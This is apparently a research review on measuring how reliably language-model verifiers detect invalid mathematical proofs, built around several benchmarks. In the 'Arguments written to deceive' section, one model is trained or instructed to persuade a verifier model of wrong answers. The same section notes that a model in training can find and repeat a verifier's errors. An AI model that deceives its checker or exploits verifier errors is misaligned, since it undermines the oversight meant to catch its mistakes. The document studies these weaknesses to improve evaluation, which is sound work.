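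| Reversed implication | Suppose a > b, so that a − b is positive. Both a and b are positive, so a + b is positive. Multiplying gives (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b² > 0, so a² > b², as given. Hence a > b. |
| False step | Since a² > b², the difference a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) is positive. A product is positive only when both factors are positive. So a − b > 0, and a > b. |

The reworded version contains the same steps in a different order, so a verifier should accept both it and the original. If the verifier rejects the reworded version, its rejections of the broken versions are weak evidence that it can detect invalid reasoning.

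In the version with the missing premise, the verifier has to notice that dividing an inequality by a + b keeps its direction only if a + b is positive, and that the argument never establishes this. The argument never uses the claim's condition that a and b are positive, so it would apply word for word to a = −3 and b = 1, where a² is larger than b² but a is smaller than b. Since it would prove a false statement equally well, it doesn't support the true one. A lenient marker might still call the proof concise because the claim states the condition, so the tester should decide beforehand whether omissions of this size count as invalid.

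Every sentence of the circular version is true, so the verifier has to compare the fact in the middle with the claim and detect that they are the same statement in different words.

The calculations in the reversed version are also correct. They start from a > b and arrive at a² > b², which proves the converse of the claim. To catch this, the verifier must keep track of what the argument assumes and what it has to prove.

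The last version relies on the rule that if a product is positive, both factors are positive, which is false because (−4) × (−2) = 8. Testing positive values of a and b with a² > b² won't expose the error, since both factors are positive in all those cases, so the verifier has to check the rule itself.

All four broken versions reach a true conclusion, so a verifier that only asks whether the claim is true will accept them all.

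### Breaking formal proofs

When proofs are in a formal language, a proof assistant can supply the labels. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, built 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs in Lean from a collection of 488 olympiad-level problems. The correct proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialized in writing formal proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect ones in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

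- It made one small change to a correct proof, such as swapping two hypotheses. For example, from a < b and b < c a proof may conclude that a < c, but it has to cite the two facts in the right order.
- It added comments defending an incorrect proof that another model had written.
- It wrote Python code in place of a proof.
- It wrote a proof with a typical model mistake, such as citing the rule 0 + n = n where the proof needs n + 0 = n.
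- It wrote a long, elaborate proof that fails.

Every incorrect proof had to be readable by Lean and fail its check, except the Python code, which isn't Lean. A filter removed proofs that failed for trivial reasons such as an unexpected symbol. Ulusan and colleagues also read 50 of the 250 pairs themselves.

A proof that Lean rejects is not an acceptable formal proof, but its reasoning may still be valid. One example of an elaborate failure first establishes that n + 0 = 0 + n and that 0 + n = n, from which the desired result, n + 0 = n, follows at once. The proof reportedly fails because the automatic command on its last line can't complete it. Most readers would accept the same argument in ordinary prose.

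The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a verifier picked the correct proof in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random each time would give 25%.

| Incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46 | 44 | 28 | 8 |
| Defensive comments | 52 | 44 | 34 | 28 |
| Python code | 72 | 96 | 100 | 46 |
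| Typical mistake | 50 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Long and elaborate | 60 | 20 | 2 | 22 |

Selene and CompassJudger are models trained to judge responses, and Gödel-Prover is trained to write formal proofs. CompassJudger averages 35% over the five categories, but only 19% without the Python pairs, which only require it to recognize a programming language. An overall score on a mixed test set therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each category.

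Only the small changes produce matched pairs. In three of the other categories, one model wrote the correct proofs and another wrote the incorrect ones, so a verifier could tell them apart by style. No verifier scored above 46% on the small changes, though with only 50 pairs the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The models are also about a year old.

Verifiers did better when they scored each proof separately and the correct one only had to score higher. Claude Opus 4.5, the best in both settings, gave the correct proof a higher score 70.1% of the time and picked it in both orders 59.8% of the time. Ties earned no credit, which may explain why two models scored exactly 0%, far below what random scores would achieve. Some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small version of the model that produced the correct proofs, picked the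 correct one 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training on correct proofs alone teaches a model to write proofs but not to find errors.

### Replacing one step or deleting several

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems, written in ordinary prose, in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps, for example by changing a number, flipping an inequality, misapplying a rule or adding an unwarranted assumption. All other steps stayed the same.

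Three models from 2025 acted as verifiers in two tasks. In the first, they received the solution up to the altered step and had to classify whether that step followed. In the second, they received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or indicate that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions, so both the TNR and the TPR can be calculated. All figures in the table are percentages.

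| Verifier | TNR, one step | TPR, one step | TNR, whole solution | TPR, whole solution | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 45.1 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 70.4 | 88.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 89.6 | 94.2 | 59.6 | 68.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps in the first task, but it also rejected 30% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy was 83%, the lowest of the three, compared with 91% for o4-mini. On whole solutions, the verifiers reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered versions and also in 40% to 55% of the intact ones. A test with only altered solutions would have greatly overstated their accuracy. Part of the difference between the tasks may come from the question, since asking which step is wrong could suggest that one is.

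The verifiers often came close to the error without finding it. When they named a step in an altered solution, it was within two steps of the one with the error 76% to 81% of the time. In the first task, the invalid steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught, which suggests that it checks calculations more reliably than reasoning in words.

To test for missing steps, Mittal and Arike randomly deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps in solutions and asked the verifiers to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the verifiers' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference rating of 2.2 for the same solutions. GPT-4.1 produced the reference ratings after seeing the deleted steps, so the comparison shows that the verifiers were more generous than a better-informed model, but not how a person would rate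 the solutions. Random deletion removes some steps that a reader can easily supply, so it doesn't always make an argument invalid.

People also have trouble detecting omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, altered explanations of moral judgments and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing premise or step, and 16% of those left intact. Models also had trouble with omissions, which were the most common error in models' unaltered reasoning. A test set with few omissions will therefore tend to make a verifier look better than it is.

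### Arguments written to deceive

The tests so far use invalid arguments that are fixed before the verifier sees them. A prover-verifier game instead trains one model to find arguments that fool another. In earlier versions, a single prover had to solve problems and write solutions that a weaker verifier could check, which lowered its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the two jobs.

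In their game, a solver trained only to get right answers writes a solution. A second model, the translator, rewrites it in one of two roles. As the honest prover, it has to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. As the sneaky prover, it has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. It receives the true answer so that it knows what to avoid. The verifier reads the problem and one rewritten solution and gives a probability v that the final answer is correct. Training minimizes

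verifier's loss = ½ × (average loss on honest solutions + average loss on sneaky solutions)

where the loss on one solution is −log v if its answer is correct and −log(1 − v) if it is wrong. A verifier that gives a sneaky solution a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3 on it. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is only 0.1.

Kim and Lee prove that at the game's equilibrium the honest prover always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier is also complete, meaning it fully accepts every honest solution with a correct answer, and sound, meaning it assigns zero probability to any solution with a wrong answer, however it is written. Training only approximates this equilibrium. Using small models and grade-school word problems, they alternated between training the translator and the verifier for two rounds. The honest prover's accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a prover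 trained in the older kind of game reached 22.3%. In the second round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

The same method can produce test cases, since a sneaky prover is trained to find the weaknesses of one verifier. If the verifier was trained on a sneaky prover's output, a fair test needs a new sneaky prover trained against the finished verifier. The game also labels solutions by their final answers, so it doesn't train the verifier to reject invalid arguments that reach right answers.

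A simpler test is to instruct an existing model to deceive the verifier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer to each question and told it to defend a wrong one. The verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that didn't know about the deception and could question Sonnet for up to twelve rounds before deciding. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In a second set of runs, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 of 198 wrong answers (9.1%), but the difference could easily be noise (McNemar's test on the paired questions, p = 0.307).

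These rates are hard to interpret without the true positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports comparable runs in which the same two models discussed the same questions without deception. The verifier accepted 101 of the prover's 151 right initial answers unchanged (67%) and 7 of its 47 wrong ones (15%). It therefore accepted few wrong answers unchanged, but it also failed to accept a third of the right ones.

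The verifier accepted the prover's honest mistakes more often than its deliberate ones, but there were only 47 honest mistakes, so the 95% interval for their acceptance rate runs from about 6% to 28%. If the difference is real, the choice of questions may explain it. The deceptive runs covered all 198 questions, including easy ones that the verifier could probably answer itself, while honest mistakes occur mainly on questions that are hard for the prover. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the same verifier accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance there did not indicate that an answer was correct.

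The deception results also apply only to the two sets of instructions Zhang and colleagues tried. Testing more questions would make the rates for those instructions more precise, but wouldn't show how well a different prover could do. A prover trained against this verifier, or one that could submit many defences and keep whichever succeeded, might deceive it much more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model in training can find and repeat it.

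A verifier's errors can be limited for every prover only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the prover says. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements. If at least one requirement fails, checking one at random exposes the problem with a probability of at least 1/100. If the checker carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a false claim passes one check with probability 1 − 0.9/100 = 0.991 in the worst case, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. Haiku chose its own questions and could accept an answer without asking any, so no comparable guarantee limits its errors.

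### Are injected errors easier to catch than natural ones?

The best direct comparison of natural and injected faults comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether circuit code met its specifications. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a faulty version written by a language model and a version with one fault injected automatically into correct code, such as a different operator. The models missed the natural fault in 28 of 504 judgments and the injected fault in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests this is because an injected fault changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code generated to look right.

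Two further studies suggest that the source of an error affects how easily a verifier catches it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models each judged wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, after allowing for how lenient it was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. So errors from another source may be too easy a test for a model that has to check its own work. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) notes that models asked to insert mistakes often labelled them as mistakes in the text, or made implausible ones.

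Careful people may insert better errors than models do. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* compares two sets of 48 flawed solutions to the same six olympiad problems. Experts wrote one set by choosing a mark, selecting the parts of the marking scheme that the solution should fail, and damaging the matching parts of a correct proof. A model wrote the other set by a similar method, criticizing and revising its own drafts. Graders' agreement with the intended marks was 0.07 lower on the experts' set, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

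Injected errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones. Someone who makes a mistake in line 4 normally builds on it in line 5. If a tester alters line 4 and leaves the rest alone, line 5 still follows from the original version, and the mismatch reveals the alteration.

In other respects, injected errors are harder to catch. A weak model's failed proof may contain several mistakes and end in an absurd result, so the verifier has many chances to reject it. When a single step is altered in an expert's proof, the verifier has only one mistake to find, and the conclusion is still true. Evaluators should therefore test on both kinds of error and report the results separately. Results on natural errors show how well the verifier will perform in use, at least for the models that made those errors. Injected errors help identify which kinds of flaw it can detect.

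### Checking the test set

An edit meant to break an argument may leave it valid. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of correct and faulty circuits, with every label confirmed by a simulator. Closer inspection showed that six of the "faulty" circuits behaved exactly like the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six pairs accounted for half of the faults that the models had apparently missed. In C²-Faith, all three verifiers caught 80% of the altered steps, which is good evidence that those alterations worked. The rest could be subtle errors or harmless changes.

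People who understand the subject therefore need to confirm that each edit breaks the argument and introduces no other error. Two annotators did this for Park and colleagues and found the intended error in 95.8% of the altered explanations and an unintended one in 3.3%. If time is short, it makes sense to start with the arguments labelled invalid that most verifiers accept, since wrong labels tend to be more common there. The tester should also read some that verifiers reject, because correcting only the labels that count against the verifiers would inflate their scores. Graders will still disagree on some partial marks. The two experts who graded the human-made olympiad set gave the same mark out of 7 in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%.

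Each damaging edit also needs a neutral edit of about the same size. In the worked example, the version with the missing premise is one sentence shorter than the original. A fair control would add an unnecessary sentence to the original, such as "This is the usual formula for a difference of two squares", and then delete it. If the verifier's score drops as much for this deletion as for the damaging one, the verifier is responding to the change in length or flow. Tone also needs a control, because participants in Park and colleagues' study were less likely to report an error when the explanation sounded confident.

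Length and style shouldn't reveal which version is invalid. A simple check for length is to treat word count as a verifier's score and calculate its AUROC, which should be close to 0.5. If a model rewrote the invalid versions, it should rewrite the valid ones too, so that both share its style.

The last danger is unnoticed damage to one side of the pairs. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case from Ballı's own research, in which models had to choose between a true and a false answer about a short text. One model, GLM, was right 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap first appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. When a different model wrote the false answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which seemed to show that it had trouble specifically with the first model's false answers.

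The program had applied the same five-token limit to the verdicts and to the answers the first model wrote. The false answers in Turkish were two words long on average, and most were the beginnings of polite opening phrases. About 12% were identical to the true answer. When Ballı raised the limit, the effect disappeared and GLM got every item right. Repeating the experiment, enlarging it and adding a controlled comparison had all made the false result more convincing, and Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers.

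A program can catch some faults of this kind if the invalid version comes from a fixed edit to the valid one. Ballı made a test set from 50 sentences by changing one number in 30 of them and deliberately leaving the other 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20. In a set of matched pairs, the same comparison can confirm that the versions differ only in the intended place, but it can't show whether the difference matters.

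If a model wrote the invalid arguments freely, someone has to read them. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating any results, and reporting the average length and the share of fragments and exact copies. If a fault affects a share p of the items, the chance that none of n random items has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a tester has to read 13 if the fault affects 30% of them, 21 if it affects 20%, and 44 if it affects 10%. The mislabelled circuits in Mahmud's set made up 5% of the pairs, so a tester would have to read 90 random pairs for the same chance of seeing one.

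## How well models judge mathematical proofs and solutions

The most direct evidence on how well verifiers judge proofs comes from collections of proofs that language models wrote and experts marked.

### VerifierBench

*AdvancedMathBench* has two parts: a test of how well models write proofs, and VerifierBench, which tests how well they check them. VerifierBench contains 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level results, each with an expert's verdict and analysis.

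The proofs are harder to judge than a random sample would be. The researchers first had a mid-sized model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check every proof several times. They dropped problems whose proofs it consistently accepted, dropped individual proofs that were trivial for it to judge, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Error rates on an unselected collection would probably be lower.

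The experts annotated each proof from beginning to end, whereas many earlier collections record only the first error. A model's proof may contain a notation slip in one step and an error that invalidates the whole argument several steps later, and recording only the first would miss the more serious one. The experts therefore located the first fatal error and listed the recoverable errors, which need only a small correction or an extra line of justification.

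Ten verifier models, one of them run at two levels of reasoning effort, judged each proof four times. They saw only the problem and the proof. The table gives average percentages. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, so it falls further below balanced accuracy the more the two rates differ. The last column counts a rejection as correct only if the verifier's reasons were also right.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | TNR with right reasons |
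|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76 | 76.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76 | 76.0 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 75 | 73.9 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74 | 74.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 73 | 68.9 | 43.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 72 | 70.9 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 72 | 64.4 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 67 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
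| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 67 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 67 | 55.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 66 | 65.9 | 50.8 |

Every verifier judged valid proofs more accurately than invalid ones. Balanced accuracy varies by only ten points across the table, while TNR varies by 36, so the verifiers differ much more in strictness than in how well they separate valid from invalid proofs.

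Balanced F1 mixes a verifier's ability to tell valid from invalid reasoning with its leniency. Opus 4.8 has the lowest balanced F1 in the table, more than eleven points below GPT-5.2, yet its balanced accuracy is higher than GPT-5.2's. Most of Opus 4.8's loss in balanced F1 comes from leniency, which a different instruction or threshold might partly correct. The table gives only one point on each verifier's ROC curve, so it can't show whether such a change would help.

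### The same verifiers at different base rates

Which of two verifiers is more accurate can depend on the share of proofs that are valid. The next table applies the accuracy formula to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5-xhigh, assuming their TPR and TNR stay the same as that share changes. It also shows what share of the proofs each model accepts would be valid. All figures are percentages.

| Valid proofs in the collection | Accuracy, Opus 4.8 | Accuracy, GPT-5.5-xhigh | Accepted proofs that are valid, Opus 4.8 | Accepted proofs that are valid, GPT-5.5-xhigh |
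|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91 | 78 | 93 | 96 |
| 67 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 86 |
| 50 | 67 | 76 | 61 | 75 |
| 10 | 44 | 74 | 15 | 25 |

Which model is more accurate depends on the share of valid proofs. When 90% of the proofs are valid, Opus 4.8 is much more accurate than GPT-5.5-xhigh, but nearly all of its accuracy comes from the base rate, since a verifier that accepts every proof would score 90%. The order reverses when about two thirds of the proofs are valid, and GPT-5.5-xhigh is nine points ahead when there are equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs.

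The rankings in the last two columns don't change with the base rate. The odds that an accepted proof is valid equal the odds before checking multiplied by TPR/FPR. This ratio is 0.789/0.267 = 3.0 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.964/0.621 = 1.6 for Opus 4.8, so acceptance by GPT-5.5-xhigh is stronger evidence that a proof is valid. Rejection by Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence that a proof is invalid, because it divides the odds of validity by about 10, while rejection by GPT-5.5-xhigh divides them by about 3.5. GPT-5.5-xhigh is therefore the better choice for relying on accepted proofs, and Opus 4.8 is better for discarding proofs without losing valid ones, regardless of which model has the higher accuracy.

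### Counting the reasons as well

To measure how often verifiers reject an invalid proof for the wrong reasons, the researchers had another model compare each verifier's analysis with the expert's annotations. That model's judgments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

When a rejection counted only if the verifier gave the right reasons, the average true negative rate (the share of invalid proofs rejected) fell from 57.5% to 45.2%. The best balanced F1 fell from 76.0 to 65.1, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved into first place. The true positive rate (the share of valid proofs accepted) hardly changed, since a valid proof has no fatal error to locate.

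The strictest verifiers' scores fell the most when rejections counted only if the reasons were right. GPT-5.5-xhigh gave the right reasons for three quarters of its correct rejections (55.1 of 73.3 points), compared with 92% for Opus 4.8 (35.0 of 37.9). Strictness alone would produce a difference of this kind. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejects 21% of valid proofs, which have no fatal errors. If it is equally likely to raise unfounded objections to invalid proofs whose real error it misses, it will reject about 21% of those too. That would add roughly nine points to its true negative rate, half of the gap between 55.1 and 73.3. Incomplete explanations may account for some of the rest.

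The two verifiers that the researchers examined most closely missed similar kinds of error. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs and Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251. In about six or seven out of ten of these proofs, the missed error was one of reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument, a false claim or a miscalculation. In a little under a quarter, it was structural, meaning that the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to an earlier step. These shares depend on how common each kind of error was in the collection as well as how hard it was to catch, so they don't show that reasoning errors are the hardest to detect.

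### QEDBench

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models each attempted 272 university-level problems from ten fields, and seven judge models marked the resulting proofs, more than 1,300 in all. The judges all marked the same proofs, so differences between their marks can't come from the material. The solvers were GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research (OpenAI), Gemini 3.0 Pro (Google), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (DeepSeek). The judges were GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Unlike the verifiers in VerifierBench, the judges had a marking guide for each problem.

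Forty-eight human experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Wherever possible, two experts marked the proofs of each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. Marks ran from 0 to 1, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allowed for a small oversight but not an actual mistake. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the judges with the experts, in percentages.

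| Judge | Proofs passed | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 87.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 91 | 62.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 98 | 25.2 |

The TPRs of GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick can be calculated from the other figures, because the share of proofs that a judge passes is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR). For DeepSeek-V3, where Gonzalez and colleagues report both error rates, the formula gives 0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722, which matches the share it passed.

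DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', as Gonzalez and colleagues report, but GPT-5.2 Pro judged both valid and invalid proofs more accurately. Out of 1,000 proofs with the same mix of valid and invalid ones, DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly accept 128 and wrongly reject 83. These 211 mistakes would raise the number of accepted proofs by only 45, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. GPT-5.2 Pro would wrongly accept 123 and wrongly reject about 59. It would make fewer mistakes, but its number of accepted proofs would be about 64 too high because fewer wrongful rejections offset the wrongful acceptances.

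The judges' leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks were 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's were 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous and penalize routine steps in complex analysis that an expert would accept.

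Part of this pattern would appear even if a judge applied the same standard everywhere. Solvers found complex analysis easy and combinatorics hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. If DeepSeek-V3 had the same TPR and TNR in every field, it would pass 85% of proofs in a field where 95% are valid, ten points too few, because there would be very few invalid proofs to accept by mistake. In a field where 40% are valid, it would pass 59%, nineteen points too many. Its actual errors in average marks ran from −0.14 to +0.20, a roughly similar range, though the measures differ. Showing that a judge is more lenient in one field requires its TPR and TNR for each field, not just a difference in average marks.

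The overall rates also pool proofs of different problems. QEDBench has up to five proofs of each problem, which is enough to calculate a within-problem AUROC on the problems where some solvers succeeded and others failed. Differences in the solvers' style could still inflate that AUROC.

### Checking step by step

A verdict on a whole proof doesn't show whether the verifier found the error. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore had 52 annotators label every step of 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Most of the annotators had graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields. They spent over 500 hours on the work, and each solution went through three rounds of review.

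Under strict rules, a step counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake, used a theorem without meeting its conditions, left out a case, or relied on an earlier incorrect step. Of the 1,860 steps, 780 were incorrect. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. In one task, the verifier labelled every step, and the solution counted as rejected if any label was negative. In another, it had to identify the first incorrect step. The table gives percentages for five of the verifiers.

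| Verifier | TPR, steps | TNR, steps | TPR, whole solution | TNR, whole solution | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 88.1 | 79.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 97.6 | 16.5 | 1.3 |

GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but identified the first faulty step in only 99. Rejecting a flawed solution is easier because it takes only one negative label, even on the wrong step. This also means that marking one correct step as wrong is enough to reject a valid solution, so GPT-5's TPR was lower on whole solutions than on steps.

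The weaker verifiers failed by approving nearly everything, as the lenient ones in VerifierBench did. One of them, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials after checking it at a single point. In another solution, it accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

The 780 incorrect steps provide less evidence for the step-level rates than their number might suggest. A verifier that overlooks the original mistake will usually approve the steps that depend on it, so one oversight can count as several misses.

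A model's score on one collection is also a poor guide to its score on another. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced F1 of 58.0 at finding the first error in ProcessBench, an older collection with easier problems and weaker solvers, but 2.5 on the same task in Pandit and colleagues' collection. GPT-5 had a TNR of 93.7 on whole solutions in that collection, while its successor GPT-5.5-xhigh had 73.3 in VerifierBench. This gap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a worse verifier, because VerifierBench consists of proofs chosen because a model judged them inconsistently, while Pandit and colleagues filtered solutions only for their format and counted any unsupported step as an error.

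### Marks out of seven

Competition markers give partial credit, and a verifier can do the same. Ma and colleagues built a collection called ProofBench to test such marking. It contains 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 competition problems, with expert marks from 0 to 7. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. (The collection has nothing to do with Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which tests formally verified proofs and on which four models scored 100% by late October 2026.)

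Ma and colleagues' automatic grader, ProofGrader, combines several runs of a strong model that has a reference solution and a marking scheme. On a seven-point scale, its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. A single run of o3 came within one point of the experts on 76.5% of proofs when it had both documents and on 49.5% when it had neither. Its average mark was almost exactly right with both documents but 0.9 points too high without them. GPT-4o without either document marked 2.6 points too high on average.

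Ma and colleagues then had graders choose the best of sixteen attempts at each problem. Experts gave the proofs chosen by ProofGrader an average mark of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a simple pass-fail evaluator. Choosing by the experts' own marks gave an average of 4.62. Pass-fail verdicts don't help to choose between attempts when all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, but marks can still separate them.

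A grader that picks a proof worth 4 over one worth 1 raises the average even though neither proof is valid, so this result doesn't show that graded marks are better at finding valid proofs. The gain is useful for training, where partial progress deserves a higher reward, but less relevant to a mathematician who needs a correct proof. ProofGrader also differs from the simple evaluator in ways other than its scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving marks.

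*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* gives a more recent comparison of models with human markers. On its expert-made set, agreement between two experts was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fourteen models scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and below 0.54 without them. The lower figure is the relevant one for research mathematics, since a new theorem has no reference solution.

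### What makes a case hard

Zhou and colleagues studied whether error rates in verification depend on the problem, the model that wrote the solution, and the verifier. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all well behind current models. Each model attempted 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times. Each also judged eight solutions per problem from each of the 15 models, half of them correct where possible. They measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average failure rate.

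As problems became easier, verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions (TPR), but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in TPR to verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, they often reject a correct answer because their own is wrong. In 39.1% of wrongful rejections on one set of hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake.

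The labels may exaggerate the effect because they are based on final answers, and a right answer to a hard problem is more likely to come from faulty reasoning or luck. Some of the rejections that Zhou and colleagues counted as errors may have been correct.

The expert labels in *AdvancedMathBench* allow a partial check. On 91 proofs of doctoral qualifying-exam problems, with reasons counted, GPT-5.5-xhigh's TPR was 53%, down from 79% on the whole of VerifierBench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 78% to 68%. But Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 accepted at least as large a share of valid proofs as they did on the full benchmark. So on proofs this advanced, mainly the strict verifiers became less willing to accept valid ones. This reversed the order of the two verifiers compared earlier. Opus 4.8 had a balanced F1 of 63 on these proofs and GPT-5.5-xhigh had 58, whereas on the full benchmark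 they had 51 and 65. Although 91 proofs is a small sample, the overall table is not a reliable guide for choosing a verifier for doctoral-level work.

The strength of the model that wrote the solution mainly affected TNR. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without following the mathematics. A strong model that overlooks a case early tends to build a consistent argument on the oversight. Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern with human labels. They tested three models on one another's work, and all three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced a larger number of fully correct solutions, so an author's success rate is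 only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, so using a stronger model to write proofs may only slightly raise the share of accepted proofs that are valid. Suppose the share of a model's proofs that are valid rises from 30% to 60%, while the verifier's TPR stays at 0.9 and its TNR falls from 0.68 to 0.17. The share of accepted proofs that are valid then rises only from 55% to 62%.

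### Proving and checking

Zhou and colleagues found a strong, roughly linear relation between a model's success at solving problems and its balanced accuracy as a verifier. The relation held well for problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 however strong the verifier was. On easy problems, it rose steeply only for models that already solved about 90% of them.

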